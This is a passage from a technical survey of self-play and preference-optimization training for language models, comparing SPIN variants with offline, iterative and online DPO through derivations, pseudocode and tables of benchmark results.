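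The targets may not limit SPIF's rewards either. With $\lambda=0.001$, a reward of 0.5 would require the log-probability of an expert answer to rise by 500, and few answers have log-probabilities low enough for that. In the formula as printed, the last term, with $\zeta=0.001$, limits rewards far more. For a single expert answer, it lowers the best value of $r$ from 500 to about 1. Much like a KL penalty, it penalizes large departures from the previous model. Removing the term lowered Qwen3-4B's average over four benchmarks by 0.6 points, mostly because of a lower HellaSwag score. Li and colleagues also tried targets of ±2 and ±0.125, and both did worse than ±0.5.

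A bounded target does not guarantee stable training. *SPACE* also tests a self-play version of IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss to aim for a fixed gap between the two responses. When Zephyr-7B was trained this way, its GSM8K score fell from 32.3 to 16.7 in the third round and did not recover. Unlike SPIF, this method bounds only the gap, so the probabilities of both responses can still fall together.

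### Training against older models

Alami and colleagues kept SPIN's loss but changed which models generate the rollouts. They used a history length $h$, the number of most recent models that contribute equally. With $h=1$, all rollouts come from the latest model. With $h=2$, they come from Chen and colleagues' even mixture of the two latest models. With unlimited $h$, they come equally from every earlier model, an idea from game theory called fictitious play. In the fourth round, for instance, each of three earlier models supplies a third of the 100,000 rollouts.

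Older rollouts discourage the model from returning to mistakes it has already corrected. Alami and colleagues call fictitious play promising from the third round on, in addition to the modest benefit of $h=2$ over $h=1$ described earlier. Li and colleagues mixed in the previous round's data when they ran SPIN, and none of their three models had a lower average in the second round than in the first. In the *SPACE* run on Mistral-7B, without that mixing, the average dropped by 0.7 points. The experiments differed in other ways, so this comparison only suggests that mixing in older data helps.

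Their method, α-SPIN, also adds a KL penalty towards the starting model $p_0$. The two penalties combine into one, with the reference model

$$p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\propto p_t(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,p_0(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=1$ this is SPIN, and with $\alpha=0$ the reference stays fixed, as in DITTO. The penalty limits how far the model can drift over many rounds, but it also moves the stopping point. Repeating the argument for Theorem 5.4 with this reference and rollouts from $p_t$ alone shows that exact rounds stop changing the model at

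$$p(y\mid x)\propto p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)^{1-w}\,p_0(y\mid x)^{w},\qquad w=\frac{(1-\alpha)\lambda}{1+(1-\alpha)\lambda}$$

If $\alpha=0.9$, the starting model's share $w$ is about 1% with $\lambda=0.1$ but a third with $\lambda=5$. A large share would limit what the model can learn when the experts are much better than the starting model, but it could be useful when the expert data are scarce or flawed.

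α-SPIN also takes its rollouts from a different distribution than its reference model. Sampling from the reference directly is hard, because it multiplies the probabilities of whole responses from two models. Alami and colleagues trained a separate sampler to approximate it and concluded that the approach needs more work.

### A comparison from outside

The results above comparing GSIL, T-SPIN, SPIF and α-SPIN with SPIN all come from the teams that designed these methods. For SPACE, another team's results are available, from Li and colleagues' comparison of SPIN and SFT. The table gives the mean score on ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande after three rounds.

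| Model | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64.78 | 65.70 | 66.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.47 | 64.81 | 65.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.35 | 73.62 | 74.02 |

In an outside test, SPACE beat SPIN on all three models, by 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 points. These leads are smaller than those reported in *SPACE*, where the Mistral-7B scores give a lead of 1.1 points on the same four benchmarks after the same number of rounds. On GSM8K, the lead was 5.3 points in *SPACE* and 0.4 in the outside test. The two teams used different versions of Mistral-7B, and the outside test gave SPIN the benefit of older rollouts, which may explain some of the difference.

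SPIF did best on every model, but its own designers ran the experiment. The comparison also ends after the third round, where SPIN peaked in the five-round runs, so it cannot show whether SPACE or SPIF prevents the later decline.

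## Offline, iterative and online sampling

A SPIN round in the original experiments lasted roughly 1,560 to 3,120 weight updates, all on rollouts from before the round began. A developer could instead generate new rollouts for every update. People call these schedules "offline", "iterative" or "online", but they often use the same words for a mixture of three separate choices:

- how often the model that generates the rollouts gets the latest weights
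- whether the reference model ever changes, and when
- who or what decides which response is better

A theorem by Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, shows that these choices affect the result in different ways. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $p_w$ and $p_l$. The policy that exactly minimizes the DPO loss is then

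$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_w(y\mid x)}{p_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Theorem 5.4 on SPIN is the special case with $p_w=p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_l=p_{\text{ref}}=p_t$. The winner and loser are independent in SPIN, but not when a judge compares two rollouts, because which one wins then depends on both.

### Four sampling schedules

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe the sampling schedule with one number, the synchronization interval $s$, which is the number of weight updates between refreshes of the generating model. In the pseudocode below, `p` is the policy in training, `g` is the copy that generates rollouts and `ref` is the reference model. The function `make_pairs` samples responses and marks one as chosen, and `dpo_step` performs one weight update.

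Offline DPO never refreshes the generator. A developer can also skip the sampling and use an existing preference dataset.

```
# Offline: s = infinity
pairs = make_pairs(p, all_prompts)
for batch in pairs:
    p = dpo_step(p, ref, batch)
```

Iterative DPO refreshes it after one or more passes over the whole dataset.

```
# Iterative: s = one or more passes
for each round:
    g = copy(p)
    pairs = make_pairs(g, all_prompts)
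    for batch in pairs:
        p = dpo_step(p, ref, batch)
```

Semi-online DPO refreshes it after a fixed number of updates, usually long before a pass is complete.

```
# Semi-online: for example, s = 10
for step = 0, 1, 2, ...:
    if step is a multiple of s:
        g = copy(p)
    batch = make_pairs(g, next_prompts)
    p = dpo_step(p, ref, batch)
```

Online DPO always samples from the current policy.

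```
# Online: s = 1
for step = 0, 1, 2, ...:
    batch = make_pairs(p, next_prompts)
    p = dpo_step(p, ref, batch)
```

With $s=10$, the rollouts are between zero and nine updates old, or 4.5 on average. Only online DPO is on-policy at every step.

The boundary between iterative and semi-online training depends on the size of the dataset. Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts in batches of 32 for their chat experiments, so a full pass took about 32 updates, and $s=100$ would have meant about three passes per refresh. Their math dataset had about 260,000 problems, and a pass in batches of 64 would take about 4,000 updates, so $s=100$ was clearly semi-online.

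Other papers use "online DPO" more narrowly. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, the current policy is also the reference model at every step. Pan and colleagues analyze a version with fixed chosen responses and newly generated rejected ones, which is closer to SPIN. The synchronization interval alone doesn't determine which model is the reference or whether the chosen responses are fixed.

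### Resetting the reference model

None of the four listings changes `ref`. A developer can leave it at the starting model or add `ref = copy(p)` at any point in the loop, so the reference and the generator don't have to be updated at the same time. SPIN does reset the reference whenever it refreshes the generator, and the review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) writes the SPIN loss with the same weights in both roles.

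Lanchantin and colleagues treated updates to the reference model and the generator as separate choices. For online and semi-online training on math, they updated the reference along with the generator, because the model's answers otherwise tended to become extremely short. For chat, they kept the reference fixed under every schedule. DITTO, which imitates one person's writing style, did much better with a fixed reference, so the best choice seems to depend on the task.

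### Who picks the winner

In SPIN, the expert response always wins. The other methods need a judge, and they differ mostly in what that judge is.

For chat, a separate reward model usually scores the responses. Lanchantin and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to score several rollouts per prompt, then paired the highest-scoring rollout with the lowest. For math, they used an answer checker and paired a random correct rollout with a random incorrect one. If a prompt's rollouts were all correct or all incorrect, they had no pair to train on. In their runs on mixed chat and math data, this removed about half the math prompts from each batch.

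Online AI feedback (OAIF), which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a language model as the judge. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), OAIF samples two responses from the current policy at each training step and prompts the judge to choose between them. Using human raters at every step would be too expensive. OAIF can use the DPO loss or the loss of a related method.

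Self-rewarding language models, introduced by Yuan and colleagues in the same year, do without the second model. In each round, the previous round's model generates the responses and then follows a grading prompt to judge them.

DICE also lets the model judge itself, but without a grading prompt. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, start with a model that has already been through DPO on human preferences. Its log-ratio reward therefore contains some information about what people prefer. Each round samples several responses per prompt from the latest model, $p_{t-1}$, and scores them with

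$$\lambda\log\frac{p_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{p_{t-2}(y\mid x)}-\alpha|y|$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response in characters. The best and worst responses form a pair, and DPO trains on it with $p_{t-1}$ as the reference. The length penalty matters because the plain log-ratio strongly favored long answers. Without it, the winners in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. DICE searches for the value of $\alpha$ that brings this difference closest to zero, and $\alpha=0.023$ reduced it to −21. Each round also mixes in some of the original human preference pairs, since the model's own reward is only a rough proxy for what people want.

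SPPO does not pick a winner at all. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, sample responses from the previous round's model and use PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, to estimate how often each response would beat the others. If $w$ is that win rate, training fits the log-ratio of each response to a target with a squared loss:

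$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\big(w-\tfrac12\big)\right)^2$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the change. A response that wins exactly half the time should keep its probability. Using win rates also avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption that every response has a single score, which fails if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

| Method | New rollouts | Reference model | Responses compared | What decides |
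|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Never | Fixed | Two stored responses | A person, a model or a rule, before training |
| SPIN | Every round | Previous round's model | Expert response and a rollout | Nothing; the expert response always wins |
| Iterative DPO with a reward model | Every round | Fixed or previous round's model | Rollouts | A separate reward model |
| Self-rewarding models | Every round | As in iterative DPO | Rollouts | The model itself, with a grading prompt |
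| DICE | Every round | Previous round's model | Rollouts, plus some old preference pairs | The model's log-ratio reward, minus a length penalty |
| SPPO | Every round | Previous round's model | Each rollout against the others | Win rates from a small preference model |
| OAIF | Every step | Fixed | Two rollouts | A language model |

SPIN is thus an iterative method, not an online one. Only its rejected responses come from the model, and it needs no judge. Methods that use a judge to choose among rollouts can surpass any set of demonstrations if the judge is good enough, but they can also learn the judge's mistakes.

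### A "SPIN" recipe that is really online DPO

Software documentation does not always distinguish these methods. The open-source training library verl has a component named SPIN, which verl's *Recipe* (2025) describes as inspired by the 2024 paper. In this component, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt in a batch. A reward model or a rule ranks them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs with the function `compute_online_dpo_loss`. The documented example uses grade-school math problems from GSM8K and ranks the answers with a rule. An optional setting, `ref_update_freq`, controls how often the reference model changes.

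This code implements online DPO with a judge. The model generates both responses in each pair, and the expert's written solution is never used as the chosen response, so we would learn little about SPIN from running it. The trained model could improve on the dataset's solutions, which SPIN cannot reliably do, but the code would need a reward model to work on a set of chat demonstrations.

The documentation describes the method as online DPO and links it to a suggestion in the SPIN paper that the target distribution could change during training, but someone who reads only the method's name could compare the wrong methods. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes another library's version of SPIN, which does follow the original algorithm. The quickest way to tell which method a library implements is to check where the chosen responses come from.

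### SPIN with a refresh at every step

Making SPIN fully online, with fresh rollouts and an up-to-date reference at every step, might not improve it, because every step would then be the start of a new round, where SPIN's average gradient points in the same direction as the SFT gradient.

To find the exact factor between the two, write the gradient of the SPIN loss for one prompt, leaving $x$ out of the notation. Let $p_g$ be the model that generates the rollouts and $z$ the margin between the two log-ratio rewards:

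$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SPIN}}=-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}},\;y'\sim p_g}\Big[\sigma(-z)\big(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y')\big)\Big]$$

If the reference is a copy of the current policy, both log-ratios are zero. Every pair then has $z=0$ and a weight of $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$. If the rollouts also come from the current policy, their average contribution is

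$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y')\big]=\sum_{y'}p_\theta(y')\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y')}{p_\theta(y')}=\nabla_\theta\sum_{y'}p_\theta(y')=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Only the expert term remains:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SPIN}}=-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big]=\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}}$$

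The rollout term averages to zero for each prompt separately, so the result also holds on a finite dataset with one expert response per prompt.

A two-response example confirms the factor of $\lambda/2$. Experts give the first response 80% of the time, and the model gives each response half the time. The model has a single weight $\theta$, with $p_\theta(y_1)=\sigma(\theta)$. At $\theta=0$, the derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second, so the negative gradient of the SFT loss is $0.8\times0.5-0.2\times0.5=0.3$. In SPIN, 40% of pairs have the first response as chosen and the second as rejected, and each contributes $\lambda/2$ to the negative gradient. Another 10% have the reverse order and contribute $-\lambda/2$ each. Pairs of identical responses contribute nothing. The total is $0.3\times\lambda/2$, which is $\lambda/2$ times the SFT value.

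The rollouts still add noise. After the SFT and SPIN updates are rescaled to the same average, the variance of the update from a single example is 0.16 for SFT and 0.41 for SPIN. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) notes that, in general, the average gradient of contrastive training can match that of maximum likelihood while its variance is larger.

This result is older than SPIN. In *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, Goodfellow (2014) studied noise-contrastive estimation where the noise comes from a new copy of the model after every step. He called this self-contrastive estimation and proved that its expected gradient is exactly half the maximum-likelihood gradient. His loss scores each sample separately, as SPACE's does, so the proof applies directly to SPACE. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) reaches the same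 conclusion and adds that this relationship no longer holds if the noise comes from an older model.

Swamy and colleagues proved that, for language models, SPIN with a linear loss and on-policy rollouts has the same expected update as SFT. This holds even if the reference model is out of date, because a linear loss weights all pairs equally. With SPIN's logistic loss, the equivalence also requires a current reference. Pan and colleagues found that their version of online DPO, which keeps the chosen responses fixed, essentially reduces to SFT with an added penalty for diverging from the reference.

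Goodfellow's proof also points to a possible bug in the code. If the reference is the same object as the policy, the log-ratio is zero for any weights, and the model learns nothing. The reference must be a copy that the gradient treats as constant. Even then, the loss before each step is exactly $\log2$ on every pair, so developers can't use it to track progress.

### What out-of-date rollouts contribute

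SPIN can therefore differ from SFT in expectation only because its rollouts or its reference are out of date. To see how much each contributes, suppose in the same example that the policy's probability of the first response has risen from 50% to 70% since the last refresh, the experts' probability is still 80%, and $\lambda=0.1$. The third column below gives the push towards the first response in units of $\lambda/2$ times the SFT gradient. The last column shows where training would settle without another refresh of the old model.

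| Rollouts | Reference | Relative push | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | 1.0 | 80% |
| Current | Old | 0.84 | 78% |
| Old | Current | 3.0 | 100% |
| Old | Old (as in SPIN) | 2.8 | Almost 100% |

At this value of $\lambda$, nearly all the difference comes from the old rollouts. They contain the second response half the time, but the policy now gives it only 30% of the time, so the loss keeps correcting a mistake the policy has partly fixed. The push is almost three times as strong as in the fully online version, and it continues after the policy passes the experts' 80%.

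The old reference restrains the model slightly. With rollouts from the current model and a fixed reference, training settles at a compromise between the experts and the reference, as it does in α-SPIN with $\alpha=0$. In this example, the compromise would be 67% if $\lambda$ were 1 instead of 0.1.

Fresher data are therefore not always better for SPIN. Rollouts can be too old, as Chen and colleagues found in the original SPIN experiments. But if SPIN refreshed both models at every step, it would be a noisier form of SFT that requires more compute. Any systematic advantage over SFT has to come from refreshing the models at a rate between these extremes.

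### The same limit with a judge

When a judge labels the pairs, fully online training does not reduce to SFT. Suppose that both responses come from the current policy, the reference is also current, and the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $P(y_1\succ y_2)$. Every pair again has a weight of one half. Averaging over the two possible labels gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim p_\theta}\Big[\big(2P(y_1\succ y_2)-1\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_1)-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_2)\big)\Big]$$

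Swapping the names of the two responses shows that both gradient terms contribute equally, so it is enough to keep one and double it. Let $w(y)$ be the probability that $y$ beats a random response from a frozen copy of the policy. The constant −1 drops out because the average of $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ is zero, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}}=-2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[w(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big]=-2\lambda\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[w(y)\big]$$

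The last average is the policy's win rate against its frozen copy. Each step of online DPO is therefore, on average, a policy-gradient step that raises this win rate. The copy has to stay frozen during the gradient computation because a policy's win rate against itself is always 50%.

As a check, suppose the model gives two responses equally often and the judge prefers the first 75% of the time. Half the pairs contain both responses. The first response wins in 37.5% of all pairs and loses in 12.5%, so the push is $(0.375-0.125)\times\lambda/2=0.125\lambda$. Counting identical pairs as ties, the first response has a win rate of 0.625 against the frozen copy, and the second has 0.375. The derivative of the overall win rate is therefore $0.25\times(0.625-0.375)=0.0625$, and multiplying by $2\lambda$ also gives $0.125\lambda$.

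The closest published result is about IPO, which is similar to DPO but uses a squared loss. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024) proves that the expected gradient of online IPO matches the self-play update in a game where each player maximizes its win rate minus a KL penalty. If the reference model is the current policy, the gradient of that penalty is zero, and IPO and DPO both weight all pairs equally. The IPO result then agrees with the result above up to a constant.

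With a fixed reference, online DPO and online IPO stop at different policies. If the reference gives both responses equal probability and both methods use a penalty weight of 1, online DPO gives the preferred response a probability of 75%, and online IPO gives it 56%. Calandriello and colleagues proved that, for two responses, the methods share a stopping point only if the judge is indifferent. They also showed that online DPO can stop at the ordinary RLHF solution if the judge's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

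Resetting the reference at every step removes these stopping points, just as iterative DPO does by resetting it every round. The policy would then keep moving towards the preferred response unless training ended early.

Online DPO is also closely related to GRPO, the group-based algorithm that GAD and RARO use. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards and without GRPO's usual clipping, the GRPO gradient is an average over pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. For a group of $K$ responses with $m$ correct and $n$ incorrect, the weight on the average difference is $\sqrt{mn}/K$. In a group of eight, that is 0.5 if half are correct and 0.33 if only one is. DPO uses the same pairwise differences with different positive weights.

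### The cost of frequent sampling

Generating text is slow because a model produces one token at a time, whereas training can process all the tokens of a finished response at once. Offline and iterative methods can spread generation across many machines, since all the prompts are available and the generator does not change during generation. In the simplest online setup, training has to wait for the longest response in each batch. Semi-online training falls in between because it can generate responses to all the prompts within an interval in parallel, so Lanchantin and colleagues expect larger speed-ups as $s$ increases.

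Frequent sampling also needs more memory. Online DPO keeps a generator, a reference model and often a reward model running alongside the policy. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about 16 GB, while SPPO's PairRM takes less than 1 GB. SPIN and answer checkers don't need this memory, and DICE needs the two latest versions of the model to compute its scores. When the pairs are ready before training, a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, store them and unload that model. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs for training and 8 more for inference in most of their runs, and ran the generator, reference and reward models separately from the trainer.

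Asynchronous systems reduce waiting by letting the generator continue while the policy trains, but the rollouts are out of date when they reach the trainer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates policy updates during generation from those made while a finished response waits in a queue. Long responses accumulate more of the delay during generation, and they often belong to harder problems. Discarding the oldest responses may therefore remove too many responses to hard problems.

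Old samples are a known problem for policy-gradient methods, which often correct for them by weighting each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. These ratios can become extreme. If every token in a 1,000-token response becomes 1% more likely, the response becomes about 21,000 times more likely. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a few responses then dominate the update, and its method lowers the learning rate when this happens. In the experiments of *GAC* (2026), GRPO got worse as the delay between sampling and training grew, and it collapsed when the delay reached 32 updates. After a correction to the gradients was added, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a delay of 16 updates scored 53.7%, compared with 53.8% for training without delay.

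DPO does not use these ratios, so it avoids this source of instability. The effect of old samples depends on how the winner is chosen. With a Bradley–Terry judge and a fixed reference, old samples change which comparisons the policy trains on, but the ideal policy stays the same as long as every response has some chance of being sampled. In SPIN, old samples also change the ideal policy, as they did in the later rounds of the original recipe.

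## Experiments comparing offline, iterative and online DPO

DPO usually works better on recent responses from the model being trained than on a fixed set of stored responses. One main explanation is that fresh samples contain the model's current mistakes, so training can correct them. The other is that iterative and online methods use a separate judge, whose labels may be more reliable than those in the original data.

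### How often to refresh the rollouts

Lanchantin and colleagues compared the sampling schedules on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same answer checker for math and the same reward model for chat throughout. They also ran GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that GAD and RARO use.

In the table, $s$ is the number of weight updates between synchronizations. The first three tests are math problems. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4-Turbo's, adjusted for length. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult, mostly technical prompts.

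| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
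| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's gain on every test. On math, refreshing every 100 updates (6,400 problems, at 64 per update) was as good as refreshing at every update.

Chat training needed more frequent refreshes. Training with an interval of 100, or about three passes over the small chat dataset, was too unstable with the chat settings. With $s=10$, the model nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, it trailed by 7 points when GPT-4o was the judge and by less than two points when GPT-4-1106 was.

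The chat results are cleaner evidence than the math results that fresh samples help, because the reference model stayed fixed under every schedule and the main difference was the age of the rollouts. However, 1,500 updates on 1,000 prompts amount to 48 passes, which is a hard test for offline DPO because all its responses come from the starting model.

### What a fixed dataset cannot correct

The coverage argument explains why fresh samples might help. A dataset can only correct responses that it contains. Suppose a prompt has a good answer A, a mediocre answer B and a bad answer C, and the stored pair prefers A to B. The starting model gives A and B equally often and rarely gives C. Here are two models that training could produce:

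| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 87% | 2.9% | 10.1% |
| Broken | 30% | 1% | 69% |

Both models produce A thirty times as often as B, so they have the same DPO loss on this pair. C is not in the pair, so the loss does not reflect that the broken model now produces C most of the time. If the developer samples new pairs from the broken model, most will contain C, and a competent judge will mark it as worse than A.

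Guo and colleagues, who introduced online AI feedback (OAIF) in 2024, made an early comparison of offline and online DPO. According to the summary in Chen and colleagues' paper on DICE, offline DPO quickly overfitted its preference data, while training on newly judged responses was more stable and performed much better.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested possible causes of the gap in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, to train policies with 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled pairs of responses in place of human raters. The offline runs trained directly on these pairs. The online runs used a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs, so they had no additional information about the raters' preferences.

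Online training reached higher peak performance on all four tasks (summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat). It also generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Its lead was largest on summarization and helpfulness.

To test coverage, researchers saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on the same pairs in random order. This did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four tasks, but came close to the online result on the fourth, general chat.

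This result counts against a simple version of the coverage argument, in which a correction only has to appear somewhere in the data. A likely reason is that a model trained in a different order makes different mistakes, which the saved pairs may not correct. Tang and colleagues also found that a small amount of shuffling did no harm, which is consistent with the later success of semi-online DPO.

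Tang's team also tried offline training on better responses, taken from the finished online policy, but this improved the starting model only slightly. Offline training worked better on responses similar to those the starting model already gave. Using larger policies did not close the gap between offline and online training.

### Adding a separate preference model

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that earlier work overlooked the labeller. Iterative DPO usually trains a separate preference model, which they call explicit, on the original pairs and uses it to judge new responses. Offline DPO has only an implicit preference model, the policy's own log-ratio reward.

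The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, and a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model that supplied the labels and the final scores. The explicit reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same pairs. It matched the gold model's preferences more closely than the implicit reward did, and it was better at picking the best and worst of several new responses.

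A separate reward model can average out noise in the preference pairs, but it cannot add information they do not contain. The labels in this experiment were sampled from the gold model's preference probabilities, and roughly 30% favored the response with the lower gold reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels with coin flips in a test on Pythia-1.4B, DPO memorized them almost perfectly, while the explicit reward model did no better than guessing. They attribute this to the form of the DPO reward, which sums a log-ratio over every token and so has more ways to fit noise.

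Their method, DP3O, uses the explicit model without generating any new responses. The model estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response in each stored pair really is better. With $z$ for the DPO margin, the loss on a pair is

$$-q\log\sigma(z)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-z),\qquad q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p$$

With $\alpha=1$, this is the ordinary DPO loss, which always falls as the margin widens. With $\alpha=0$ and $\hat p=0.7$, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$ and rises beyond that. Training is therefore less likely to make the policy exaggerate a preference that may be wrong.

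The win rates below average comparisons with the SFT model and with the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | Win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, 3 rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO with about 42% less training time. The time saving is accurate, but "comparable" overstates the result, since DP3O closed only half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. It also took two thirds longer than offline DPO. On Mistral-7B, they report that DP3O came closer to matching iterative DPO, in about half the time. DP3O improved on offline DPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score, from 15.1 to 17.6 on Mistral-7B and from 18.2 to 19.3 on Llama-3-8B.

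### Separating samples from labels

In an additional experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran iterative DPO with the policy's own log-ratio reward as the labeller, and also combined the iterative procedure with DP3O's loss. This makes it possible to check whether either fresh samples or a better labeller is the whole explanation. Fresh samples are not if a better labeller makes a difference on stored responses, and the labeller is not if fresh samples still make a difference once the labeller is fixed.

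| Responses | Original labels or the policy's own reward | Explicit model, win-or-lose labels | Explicit model, probabilities (DP3O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 63.3% | – | 68.0% |
| Fresh in each round | 66.8% | 72.7% | 74.3% |

Neither explanation is sufficient. The explicit model added 4.7 points on stored responses. Fresh responses added 3.5 points without the explicit model and 6.3 points when both runs used DP3O's loss. These effects are similar in size, so the experiment supports the explicit model as an important cause but doesn't show that it is the main one. Lanchantin's chat results also rule out the labeller as the sole cause, because the offline and online runs used the same reward model.

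Fresh samples can even make a bad labeller more damaging. Zhang and colleagues flipped some of the labels at random before training the explicit model:

| Method | No added flips | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | 44.2% | 12.8% |
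| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO got worse in every round. By the third round, it won only 17% of its comparisons with the SFT model it started from. In each round it sampled eight responses and trained on the pair that the explicit model ranked furthest apart, so it kept selecting for that model's mistakes. Offline DPO could not select for them in this way because its responses were fixed before training.

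Results from DICE complicate the case for a separate reward model. Chen and colleagues measured how often different labellers agreed with GPT-4o on 500 pairs of responses from Zephyr-7B. The DPO log-ratio reward agreed on 69.8% of pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 pairs. With 500 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 4 points, so the 4.2-point lead over theZephyr-7B comparison's larger-data reward model could be chance. Still, the result is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. An implicit reward may be relatively good at judging its own model's responses, or the two results may differ because of the models and data used.

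DICE also shows that the benefit of fresh responses depends on how they are labelled. One more round of DPO on stored pairs brought Zephyr-7B to a length-controlled win rate of 13.4%. A round on fresh responses labelled by the plain log-ratio reward reached 13.3%. Adding the length penalty to correct that reward's bias toward long responses raised the win rate to 18.9%.

### When stored responses are better

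Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that a model's own responses can be worse training data than other models' responses. They ran two rounds of DPO on UltraFeedback prompts. Each round used either the dataset's stored responses, which other models had written, or new responses from the model being trained. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

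| Model | Start | Stored | Own | Stored, then stored | Stored, then own | Own, then stored | Own, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
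| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Llama-3 always did better when trained on its own responses, while the three weakest models always did better with stored ones, though in many cases by only about a point or less. Zephyr-7B needed stored responses in the first round and then gained far more from its own.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing alignment into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model has not yet learned what good responses look like and benefits from varied examples. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already produce good responses and benefits from higher-quality comparisons.

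They tested this by training Zephyr-7B on responses from Llama-3, which were better than the stored ones but less varied. In the first round, Llama-3's responses raised the win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the stored responses. After a first round on stored responses, a second round raised it by 8.6 points with Llama-3's responses, 3.0 with the stored ones and 12.5 with Zephyr's own, so response quality alone does not explain the gains in the second stage.

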